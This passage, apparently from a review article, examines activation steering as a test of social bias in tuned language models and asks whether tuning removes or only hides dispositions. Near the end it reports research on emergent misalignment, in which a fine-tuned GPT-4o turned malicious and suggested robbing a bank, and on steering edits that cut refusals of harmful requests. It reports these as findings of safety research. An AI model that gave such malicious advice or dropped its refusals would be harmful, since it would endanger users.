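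Both methods found little bias in the admissions and medical tasks, where most differences were below 1 point. This is reassuring, since a method that produced bias wherever it was applied would be useless as a test. The small differences also weren't due to the models ignoring their input, since grades alone accounted for between 41% and 63% of the variation in the admissions answers. But steering wasn't always the more sensitive method. Naming the applicant's race raised Qwen2.5 7B's acceptance of Black applicants by 3.2 points, while steering along two race directions gave slopes of only 0.9 and 0.1.

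The framework leaves the auditor to decide how small a slope must be to count as no bias. All six models in the audit had already been tuned to follow instructions or adapted to a profession, so the results can't show whether tuning increased, reduced or didn't change these slopes.

### What happens when the prompt names race

To see how much the results depend on the details, Cyberey and colleagues repeated the trial task with the defendant's race stated outright, as in "A black man". They also built a second race direction from passages in which people wrote either as themselves or as someone of a different race. These are the differences in conviction rates, in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants:

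| Model | Dialect changed | Race named | Steering, dialect direction | Steering, identity direction | Cosine of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.84 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 0.58 |

A researcher could report that Llama 3.1 is slightly biased against Black defendants, strongly biased in their favour, or close to neutral, depending on which column they use. Three of the four models convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often than speakers of standard English, unlike the older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested.

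Cyberey and colleagues point out that the two steering columns always have the same sign, whereas the two prompt columns can differ in sign and differ greatly in size. The agreement is close for the first three models but poor for Saul, whose headline figure of 20 points falls to under 5 with the other direction. Saul's two directions come from different layers, so their cosine of 0.58 is hard to interpret.

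Agreement between the two directions also shows only that the measurement is stable. If both directions encoded informality as well as race, both would raise convictions in a task where the only evidence is a quotation. The signs don't always agree elsewhere. For race in admissions, Llama 3.1's two slopes were −0.15 and 0.25, although both are too small to matter much.

Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated a dialect sentence with a different group from the one on its label. This could explain why changing the dialect had so little effect. It doesn't explain why naming the race, which leaves no doubt about the group, made the models more lenient towards Black defendants. Perhaps tuning made the models overcorrect when a prompt mentions race. Steering might then change the group without triggering that overcorrection.

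### Checking the audit with names

If steering has found a real bias in the credit task, a prompt with strong enough gender cues should bring it out too. Cyberey and colleagues tested this by removing the explicit gender and giving each applicant a first name from the American birth records they had used to check their gender direction. The table shows how the probability of "bad" credit changes for women relative to men, in percentage points:

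| Model | Gender stated | Names over 90% one sex | Names given to only one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −1.3 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Finance Llama 3 8B | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

(Another table in the same paper gives Qwen's first figure as −1.8.)

The results with first names are the best evidence in the audit. In Llama 3.1, the most gendered names produced almost as much bias as steering did. In the finance model, stating the gender suggested a bias against women, but both the names and steering suggested the opposite bias. Lu and Rimsky had to assume that some real prompt would move a model in roughly the same way as a steering vector, and ordinary first names seem to do so here.

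However, Llama's score more than triples between the second and third columns, which is odd because a name that belongs to a girl 95% of the time is hardly ambiguous. The exclusively male and female names may differ in some other way, such as the age or ethnicity they suggest. In Qwen, the bias grew only from −0.6 to −1.0 points as the names became more gendered, then shrank to −0.9 with names given to only one sex.

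Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. They used the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variation in the output $y$ that one variable $x_i$ accounts for:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

When the prompt included no gender or name, credit history had an index of 0.33 in Llama 3.1. Steering raised it to 0.34, and adding names raised it to 0.37. Across the five most important variables in each of four models, steering never changed an index by more than 0.01, while stating the gender changed an index by up to 0.02 and adding names changed one by up to 0.07.

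They take this as evidence that steering isolates gender, but the test can't establish that, because a push towards "bad" in general, with no connection to gender, would also pass. If a push added 5 points to every applicant's probability of "bad" credit, neither variance in the formula would change, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect how much the values vary. The audit doesn't include a matched random direction, which would have been a useful control.

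### Steering towards a dialect

The audit's main race direction comes from dialect, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a dialect direction in six tuned models with between 14 billion and 70 billion parameters. The direction is the average difference between activations for tweets in African American English and for their translations into standard English. The study treats dialect as a way of writing and explicitly avoids using it as a proxy for racial identity.

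The models read the beginning of a tweet and chose between two endings, one in African American English and one in standard English. The unsteered models chose the matching ending only 30% to 44% of the time when the beginning was in African American English, compared with 76% to 89% when it was in standard English. This bias is visible without steering, so the study is about reducing bias rather than uncovering it.

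To choose which layers to steer, the study scrambled the words that mark the dialect, then restored activations one layer at a time and measured how much each layer brought back a preference for the matching ending. It then added the dialect direction at the four layers with the largest effect, in proportion to that effect. With the overall strength $\beta$ chosen separately for each model, matching endings rose by 18 to 24 points after African American English and fell by no more than 3 points after standard English.

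Unlike the studies that used a single strength, this one measured a dose-response curve for every model. Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, and Llama 3.1 70B responded quite differently at the top of the range:

| $\beta$ | Phi-4, match after African American English | Phi-4, match after standard English | Llama 70B, match after African American English | Llama 70B, match after standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
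| 0 | 38.2% | 89.1% | 43.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.2 | 44.7% | 89.6% | 45.4% | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 49.3% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 88.0% |
| 0.6 | 58.8% | 88.3% | 60.3% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 66.5% | 75.9% | 62.5% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 70.4% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 86.0% |

Between steering strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, Phi-4 began choosing African American English endings after standard English text much more often. Its perplexity on standard English, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, also rose from 29 to 42. An older Phi model behaved similarly, but the other four models did not. The direction therefore seems to push towards African American English in general, rather than towards matching the writer's dialect. This is hard to see at low strengths because the models' preference for standard endings after standard English is strong enough to persist under moderate steering.

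The push is puzzlingly small. The direction at each layer has length 1 and the weights of the four layers add up to 1, so the formula limits the total push to a length of 1. In their climate experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of a push of length 5 from chance, and a typical activation was about 133 long. If the larger Llama's activations are anywhere near that long, a push less than 1% as long as the activation changed a fifth of the model's answers. Either dialect preference is extremely easy to shift or the formula leaves out some rescaling. Until someone settles this, $\beta$ is useful for comparing strengths within one model but not for comparing this study with others.

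Steering also affected what the models wrote. Three native speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered endings for 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered ending the better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time, and called the rest ties. They found exaggerated dialect in 5% of the steered endings and 35% of the unsteered ones. So the direction captures something that speakers recognise as dialect. Steering also worked better at the study's four layers than at randomly chosen ones, but both tests used the same dialect direction, so this comparison doesn't show what a random direction would do.

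None of this involved decisions about people, but it suggests another reading of the trial results. The race direction that Cyberey and colleagues built from dialect may work partly by making a defendant's words seem more like African American English, and the model may react to that instead of the defendant's race. Their second direction makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, except perhaps in Saul.

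### Mortgages and much larger pushes

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested the same kind of group direction at far higher steering strengths. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one applicant had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. They then forced Gemma 3 12B, a tuned model from Google, to answer "approve" or "deny". It approved 27.3% of the applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names, and the two decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

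They then computed the average difference between the activations for the two sets of names and added it at up to 40 times its natural size. They steered 100 pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with white names. When they steered these towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 at the highest strength, nearly all the approvals became denials. Steering in the reverse direction had little effect.

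Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma keeps a biased representation and learns to suppress its influence on decisions. This is possible, but a name's effect may simply be too small to change many decisions, even without suppression. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the largest push, at 40 times that difference, was about 40%. If the effect is roughly proportional to the push, a name at its natural strength would have one-fortieth of the effect. Suppose the score for "approve" exceeds the score for "deny" by 4 points on a typical approved application, and the largest push removes that lead. An ordinary name would then change the lead by 0.1 points, which would hardly affect the approval rate.

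The researchers also ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, and the researchers multiplied them by the same coefficients, so the placebo pushes were smaller. The difference would be better evidence that race matters if the placebo vectors had been scaled to the same length as the race vectors.

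The same problem affects an experiment in which Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference from a late layer and added it at layer 24. At 10 times its natural size, the late-layer vector reversed every approval, and they infer that the late layers still carry a potent signal about race. But this vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same coefficient changes the activations more.

Other models gave different results. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, it didn't reliably change any decisions. At the layers where steering had the most effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below half, so without that restriction the model would usually have produced something else. This seems to reflect the point at which steering makes the output incoherent more than a threshold for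 bias.

### Making "black" and "white" mean race

Sun and colleagues found that steering models towards representing race made them less biased. They wrote 9,232 prompts, in matched pairs, to test whether a model associates "black" or "white" with negative words, guilt or weapons. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to a grenade and white to a walkman. An implicit prompt listed "grenade" and "walkman" and told the model to write "black" or "white" after each. In Llama 3 70B, the model they started with, tuning had cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on explicit prompts but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on implicit ones.

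The tuned model still paired "black" with the negative item 93.6% of the time when an implicit prompt included an instruction to treat the two words purely as colours, almost the same rate as without the instruction. It made the equivalent pairing far less often when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words. Both results fit Sun and colleagues' explanation that, in an ambiguous context, the tuned model represents "black" as a colour and so does not activate its safeguards against racism.

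They looked for this reading in the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt into a new prompt that asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. Then they measured how the copied activation changed the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \Delta P_{\text{colour}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}.$$

A positive $r$ means the activation pushed the answer towards colour. The value was 0.188 in the tuned model and −0.022 in the base model, so only the tuned model leaned clearly towards colour. With names in the implicit prompt, the tuned model's $r$ was −0.345, so it can represent race when the context makes race obvious.

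The main steering experiment replaced the two words' activations in the implicit prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time, with activations from the text "Race: black and white". This lowered the tuned 8B model's biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18, which makes sense if the model resolves the meaning of an ambiguous word in its early layers.

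The evidence for this drop is weaker than 9,232 prompts would suggest, because each point on the graphs comes from only 40. For guilt, the rate fell from 100% to 82.5%, a change of seven answers. The confidence interval for the overall drop runs from 12 to 39 points. The overall figure also seems to use the most effective set of layers for each topic, and picking the best of many small samples tends to exaggerate an effect. For example, replacing layers 5 to 14 lowered the rate for weapons from 90% to 70%, but the lowest reported rate for weapons is 57.5%.

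Sun and colleagues also tested only full replacement of the activations, so the experiment doesn't show how the bias changes with the size of the intervention, or whether there is a threshold. They don't report what happens if the new activations come from a prompt about something else, such as paint. If those activations reduced the bias too, the original result might only show that inserting activations from another prompt disrupts the task.

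Fine-tuning the 8B model had a larger effect. The 431 training examples, written by GPT-4o, treat ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. Biased answers to implicit prompts fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, slightly below an even split. Changing only the first 20 layers worked about as well, while changing only the later ones lowered the rate to 58.7%. But many of the training examples also describe discrimination, such as one in which Black and white employees experience workplace ethics policies differently because of corporate bias. The model may therefore have learned to avoid unfair associations as well as to read the words as race.

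If recognising race activates a safeguard, the 8B model's bias on explicit prompts needs explaining. Without fine-tuning, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of these prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, even though they asked about the association directly. The 8B model may not have recognised race there either, since its $r$ for explicit prompts was 0.005, which means that the activations favoured neither reading. Fine-tuning the early layers reduced explicit bias to 11.5%, as the explanation would predict. It also reduced the share of biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%, so the benefit extended beyond the two colour words.

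Fine-tuning the later layers, or all layers, made the model choose an answer less often. It gave a positive statement instead on about 17% of questions, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning and 3.7% after fine-tuning only the early layers. Some of the improvement in the later-layer and all-layer versions may therefore come from not answering.

### Why a push towards race can raise or lower bias

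The trial results and the word-pairing results are easier to reconcile if "pushing towards race" covers two different changes. Cyberey and colleagues moved the model from white towards Black, which changed which people the task was about. Sun and colleagues moved the words "black" and "white" from colour towards race, which made it clearer that the task was about people without favouring either group.

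A made-up formula shows how the two changes could have opposite effects in the same model. Let $g$ be how strongly the model treats somebody as Black, from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be how much a safeguard reduces the resulting penalty. If the underlying penalty is 10 points, then

$$\text{penalty} = 10\,g\,(1 - s).$$

Suppose the safeguard is mostly inactive, with $s = 0.2$. Steering from $g = 0$ to $g = 1$, as in the audit, raises the penalty from 0 to 8. Making race obvious, as Sun and colleagues did, might raise $s$ to 0.7 and lower the penalty from 8 to 3. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

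The formula fails when the prompt states the defendant's race. Stating it should raise both $g$ and $s$ and leave a penalty of 3, but in the audit it made the models more lenient towards Black defendants. The penalty is negative only if $s$ is greater than 1, which would mean the safeguard overcorrects. Some independent evidence supports this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. It also found that tuning shifted the models' internal representations of gender and race towards higher hiring odds, and their representation of disability towards lower odds.

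Nobody has tested the explanation directly. Researchers could steer along the race direction twice, once with race unstated and once with a neutral sentence in the prompt that makes race relevant. If a safeguard responds to the topic, the slope should be smaller in the second case. They could also gradually replace the activations in the word-pairing task to see whether the bias falls steadily or drops once the model detects race.

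### How group directions differ from stereotype directions

Lu and Rimsky's stereotype directions produced refusals in Llama 2, while the group directions in the audit and the mortgage study produced decisions. Some of this difference comes from the answer format. Lu and Rimsky let the model write freely. For credit and admissions, Cyberey and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, and Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every answer except approval and denial, so neither format allowed a refusal. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of direction on the same questions and allow refusals.

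Steering along a group direction can also reveal bias either for or against the group. A push along a stereotype direction towards biased text can hardly reveal that a model favours the stereotyped group, but the credit task showed a preference for women that no one had built into the question. This is an advantage for an audit, although it depends on how well the direction isolates gender. Cyberey and colleagues built their gender direction from sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect common gender stereotypes, and they wanted it to include traits and occupations as well as pronouns. If those sentences describe women as careful, the direction may include that stereotype, so a push towards "woman" may also be a push towards "careful", and careful people look like good credit risks.

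Steering along a trait can help to separate these possibilities. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise and steered along it while models made hiring decisions. Hiring rates changed noticeably in every model. This alone isn't a sign of bias, because employers should prefer competent people, but a similar change along a race direction would be a serious problem. If steering towards one racial group also moves the activations along the expertise direction, and the effect on hiring disappears when researchers hold expertise fixed, the model is probably discriminating by treating that group as less competent.

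## What the dose can say about how deeply tuning changed a model

None of the bias experiments described so far steered both a base model and its tuned version. Even so, it is tempting to treat a threshold dose as a measure of how deeply tuning changed a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tuning lowered the rate of biased output.
2. A small dose along an attitude direction brings the biased output back.
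3. Tuning therefore changed what the model expresses and left the disposition in place.

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone. "Small" has to mean smaller than the dose a model without the disposition would need. The steering also has to bring back the base model's bias rather than produce a new one. Researchers could check this by comparing the two models' answers question by question.

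### Did tuning lower the bias?

Researchers can't tell whether tuning lowered the bias without measuring the base model, which most steering studies don't do. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li and colleagues used unusually good controls, including random directions of matched size and a run with the steering code switched on at zero strength. But all five of their models were tuned, as were all six in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*.

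Sun and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B before and after tuning. Tuning nearly eliminated biased answers to explicit questions but made biased word pairings more common. The argument therefore fails for word pairings, because tuning removed no bias that steering could restore.

Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that tuning changed more than the model's output. The tuned version of Llama 3 8B leaned clearly towards reading "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt was ambiguous, but the base version did not. When the researchers had each model describe its own activations in words, the tuned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model on implicit prompts.

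Part of this difference may arise because the tuned model is better at answering questions about its activations. But if the result is right, tuning changed how the model interprets an ambiguous prompt well before it chooses an answer. Such a change goes beyond expression but does not amount to removing a disposition.

### Two tuned models with the same threshold

Suppose a model has to choose between a biased and an unbiased answer, and $p$ is the probability of the biased one. The log-odds of the biased answer are $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 0 when both answers are equally likely and negative when the unbiased one is more likely. Suppose also that steering changes the log-odds in a straight line:

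$$\text{log-odds} = b + s \times \text{dose}.$$

Here $b$ is the model's lean without steering, and $s$ is the direction's influence on the answer. The model reaches even odds at a dose of $-b/s$. The formula Taimeskhanov and colleagues give for their simplified model has exactly this form when there are only two possible answers.

Take an invented base model with $b = 1$ and $s = 1$, and two tuned versions of it. Model A has $b = -3$ and $s = 1$, and model B has $b = -1.5$ and $s = 0.5$. They give biased answers at these rates:

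| Dose | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 81.8% |

Tuning changed A and B differently, but both reach even odds at a dose of 3, so reporting only the threshold would make the changes look equal. Tuning shifted the starting point in A without changing the direction's influence. In B, it shifted the starting point less but also halved the direction's influence. The full curves show the difference. A's is the base model's curve moved 4 units to the right, while B's is flatter.

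In principle, the unsteered rate gives $b$ and the threshold then gives $s$, but this works badly for models that show almost no bias without steering, which are the ones people most want to test. If a model gives no biased answers to 100 questions, its true rate could be 3% or 0.1%, so $b$ could be about −3.5 or −7. With a threshold of 3, $s$ would then be 1.2 or 2.3. Measuring several points on the curve, or recording probabilities instead of counting answers, avoids relying on that poorly measured rate.

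The curve can be flat even when the direction still has influence, because prompts respond differently. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Strengths high enough to move nearly all of them also made many completions incoherent or irrelevant. Its vectors did not represent stereotypes, but a bias benchmark could easily contain a similar mix of responsive and resistant prompts.

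Suppose half the questions have $b = 0$, the other half have $b = -6$, and all have $s = 1$. The average rate of biased answers is 25% at dose 0, 50% at dose 3 and 75% at dose 6. This average curve is flatter than B's even though the direction has its full influence on every question. Researchers should therefore fit a curve to each question, or at least to groups of similar questions, before concluding that tuning weakened a direction.

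Tuning can also strengthen a direction's influence. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared base and tuned models on directions for choosing which tool, such as an external program, to call. At the last layer steered, the tuned models' directions lined up 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely as the base models' did with the direction that raises the target word's score. If attitude directions behave similarly, a low threshold might mean only that the tuned model responds more strongly to steering. A model with $b = -6$ and $s = 2$ also reaches even odds at a dose of 3, although it gives a biased answer only 0.2% of the time without steering.

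### Removal and suppression can give the same curve

Even a complete curve for every question leaves the most important ambiguity. The starting point $b$ combines the effect of the group mentioned in the prompt with everything else that influences the answer. To separate these, let $x$ be how far mentioning the group moves the activation along the direction, and let $c$ cover everything else, including any reluctance the model learned in tuning:

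$$\text{log-odds} = c + s\,(x + \text{dose}).$$

The starting point $b$ is now $c + sx$. Keep $s$ at 1 throughout:

| Model | $c$ | $x$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tuning removed the association | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Tuning left the association and added reluctance | −7 | 4 | −3 |

Both tuned models have the same curve as A, so steering along this direction would not distinguish them at any strength. In one, mentioning the group no longer activates the stereotype, while in the other it activates the stereotype as strongly as before, but a learned tendency not to express it outweighs the activation.

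Even after tuning has removed the association between a group and a trait, steering can have a substantial effect if the direction represents the trait itself, such as forgetfulness, rather than its link to the group. The push then directly supplies what mentioning an older person no longer does. To find out whether the association survives, researchers would have to measure $x$, for example by comparing projections for prompts that differ only in the person's age. This requires no steering, but it does require a direction that represents the intended concept.

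### An intact association behind a refusal

A high threshold is no better as evidence that tuning removed a bias. Suppose tuning left both $b$ and $s$ at 1, as in the base model, and added a refusal that blocks 97% of answers at every dose. Without steering, 73% of the answers that get past the refusal are biased, the same rate as in the base model. But biased answers make up only 2.2% of all outputs without steering and 2.9% at a dose of 3, and they can never exceed 3%. The model therefore never reaches the threshold of half, and tuning appears to have changed it deeply.

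If the model stopped refusing at a dose of 8, researchers would record a threshold of 8, but this would measure the strength of the refusal. Lu and Rimsky encountered refusals even at high coefficients. Those refusals could have hidden an intact association, or there could have been little association to hide.

It helps to report the share of biased answers among the questions the model answers, but those questions may be unusual. A model that refuses nearly every question about race might answer only those whose wording hides the subject. It is safer to report refusals, biased answers and unbiased answers separately at each dose.

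### What a fair comparison needs

To find out what tuning did, researchers need dose-response curves for the base and tuned versions of the same model, because models from different families also differ in pretraining text and architecture. Ideally, they would also have a curve for the model after instruction training but before preference training, so they could see which stage moved the curve.

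Researchers also need to compare two directions for steering the tuned model, one taken from the base model and one computed in the tuned model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for truthfulness and refusal in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and got opposite results for the two.

For truthfulness, they used simple statements such as "The city of New York is in the United States" and pushed the model to change its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They measured how much of the largest possible change the push achieved. For false statements, this is

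$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P},$$

where $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and $\tilde P$ is the same quantity afterwards. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88 across six datasets, and the base model's direction between 0.66 and 0.90. The difference on any dataset was at most 0.04. Tuning seems to have left this direction and its influence almost untouched.

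Refusal was different. Du and colleagues added refusal directions while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted how often they refused:

| Direction added | Base model | Instruction training only | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Base model's direction | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| The model's own direction | 59% | 100% | 100% |

The fully tuned model was extremely easy to steer along its own direction, but the base model's direction hardly affected it. A researcher who tested only the base model's direction would conclude that tuning had removed this kind of influence. Testing only the tuned model's direction would show that the model was highly susceptible to it, but not that tuning had built much of the representation.

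Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so the base model's vector may also have changed the activations less. The model with only instruction training was made separately from the same base model, using a public dataset, so it isn't necessarily an intermediate stage of the fully tuned one. Still, the results show why an attitude study needs to test both the old and new directions. If both work at similar doses, tuning probably preserved the representation. If only the new one works, a low threshold along it is weak evidence about whether the old disposition survived.

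The prompts also have to be the same, which is hard because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Du and colleagues dealt with this by putting four worked examples before each true-or-false statement. In a bias test, the examples would have to be balanced so that they didn't suggest a stereotype.

Cyberey and colleagues set the dose by scaling each model's vector to the range that the model ordinarily represents, which is sensible for an audit but could hide an effect of tuning. If tuning halved the range along a race direction, the same nominal dose would be half as large a push in the tuned model. Also stating the dose relative to activation length would reveal the difference.

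No published study appears to have made this comparison with an attitude direction. Making it wouldn't be very difficult, because developers have released base and tuned versions of many models, including the four families that Du and colleagues used to study refusal. The available evidence comes from studies that did part of the comparison or examined other behaviours.

### Bias directions became more alike

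The closest evidence on attitude directions comes from Lu and Rimsky, who found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the gender and race directions in the tuned version of Llama 2 7B, higher than in the base model. The pairs involving religion showed the same pattern. The directions tended to grow less alike in later layers of the base model, while their similarity stayed fairly stable in the tuned model.

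A reader of their work objected that even the lower cosines were very high for a space with 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.5 would indicate a close relationship. On this view, the directions were similar before tuning, perhaps because racist and sexist text often appears in the same places on the web, and tuning only strengthened the similarity.

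The objection is right about random directions, but they are a poor baseline here. The bias directions were all built from A/B questions, and activations in language models don't spread evenly over every dimension, so directions built from A/B questions about cooking and football might also have a cosine well above 0.016. Comparing the bias directions with those would show how much of the similarity is related to bias.

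The increase still affects how to interpret a dose. Suppose each direction combines, in the same proportions, a component that the directions share and a component of its own at right angles to everything else. A cosine of 0.8 then means the shared component makes up 80% of each direction's squared length. Pushing the tuned model along "gender" would mostly push it along whatever gender and race have in common. Comparing its threshold with the base model's would therefore partly compare pushes in different directions.

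The cosines are also evidence that tuning did more than add a filter at the end, since the directions changed in the middle layers too. But Lu and Rimsky compared the gender and race directions within each model. They didn't compare the base model's gender direction with the tuned model's, so we don't know whether the original gender direction still exists alongside the new shared component.

### Toxicity after preference training

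The best-known evidence that tuning leaves dispositions in place comes from a study of toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model, to prefer non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

They then looked for what had changed. Part of each layer in GPT-2 works like a large set of switches. If $x$ is the activation coming in, that part of the layer adds

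$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

to the residual stream. Each vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely, and the corresponding $k_i$ determines which activations switch it on. The function $\sigma$ keeps the switch close to zero unless $x$ points towards $k_i$. Lee and colleagues found vectors that promote insults and swear words. Training had hardly altered these vectors, or any other weights: the cosine between each set of weights before and after was above 0.99. But many small changes elsewhere had shifted $x$ so that it switched the toxic vectors on less strongly.

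Lee and colleagues concluded that training had bypassed the capacity for toxicity without removing it. To confirm this, they made seven of the toxic vectors easier to switch on, and the score returned to 0.458. This resembles model A in the log-odds example, with a lower starting point and the machinery intact. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with the effect of the same change on the original GPT-2. If that model also became much more toxic, the return to almost exactly the old score would be partly a coincidence.

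Later work showed that switching off toxic vectors is not the main way this training reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then set the activity of the toxic vectors in each original model to the levels seen after training. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement from training, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full training cut the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, whereas changing the 256 most toxic vectors cut it only to 0.488.

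Yang and colleagues found that the rest of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts across the network. Slightly more than half of the vectors contributed less to toxicity after training, while the others contributed more, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Changing all the toxicity-reducing vectors together reproduced most of the improvement in Llama and exceeded it in GPT-2.

The correction doesn't change the finding that the weights barely moved, but it weakens the claim that tuning bypassed the disposition without changing it. Small weight changes are also weak evidence of a shallow change, because Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that the training method keeps them small by penalising the model for moving far from the original. These models were also tuned only to avoid toxic text, so the results may not apply to stereotypes in a chat model, which is tuned more broadly.

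### A malicious persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues, shows how a model can respond to steering towards a disposition it does not ordinarily show. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance. The model then became malicious on unrelated subjects. For example, it suggested robbing a bank to somebody who needed money quickly.

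To find the cause, they compared the model's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions.

Steering probably makes the original GPT-4o write like a villain because the model learned to represent villains from fiction and other text in pretraining. The argument from a small dose would imply, less plausibly, that the model was malicious all along and tuning had merely hidden it. Both the original and the fine-tuned models respond to the feature, but they differed in how active it was without any steering. The increase in that activity perfectly separated the malicious models from the others in the study. In the formula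 with $c$ and $x$, the useful evidence was therefore the value of $x$, not the effect of adding a dose.

Measuring doses could still detect a growing disposition before ordinary answers reveal it, provided that researchers compare the model with an earlier version of itself. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious code or bad health advice, the feature became substantially more active even though the model still scored 0% on the test for malice. A behavioural test can miss this change because the log-odds start so low. If $b$ rises from −8 to −5, the probability of a malicious answer rises only from 0.03% to 0.7%, and both would probably look like zero in a short test. With $s$ at 1, the same rise in $b$ lowers the threshold dose from 8 to 5.

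Wang and colleagues also reversed the malice with little training. They took a model that had become malicious by learning to write insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its malice score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. But after further training, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. They suggest that training on the original task undid more of what the model had learned, while training on another subject mainly stopped it from generalising. Two models can therefore score almost the same on a broad test while one retains more of the original behaviour, a difference that testing the behaviour directly reveals.

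### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

Researchers rarely know exactly what disposition a model had before training changed it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, avoided this problem by adding a known disposition themselves. They built steering effects into the weights of five tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse less, and another made their answers shorter. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data and measured how much of the behaviour and how much of the edit survived.

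The first edit had lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Further training on example answers, of which only about 0.1% were refusals, raised the rate to 61%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset removed only 2% of the effect. An average of 73% of the effect on answer length survived the training on example answers, although it vanished in one model.

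In all 20 runs, further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even when the old behaviour had returned almost entirely. The correlation between recovery in behaviour and recovery in the weights was only 0.23, which could be due to chance. Training did alter the weights more along the steering direction than along random directions, but almost none of that change reversed the edit.

This is strong evidence that we can't infer what happened to an earlier change from behaviour alone. The refusals returned even though the edit was still in the weights, because it no longer controlled the behaviour. By analogy, tuning could remove biased output while leaving the weights that once produced it in place, but those weights might no longer have much effect.

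Glass and colleagues didn't steer the models again after the further training, but they expect that the original direction would no longer control the recovered behaviour. If so, a researcher steering along it would find a high threshold and might conclude that training had erased the edit, even though more than 99% of it was still intact. Steering these models again would be a useful experiment because the right answer is already known. But an edit that researchers add along a single direction is much simpler than an association learned from billions of sentences, so a test that works on the edit might not work on stereotypes.

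### Depth as robustness

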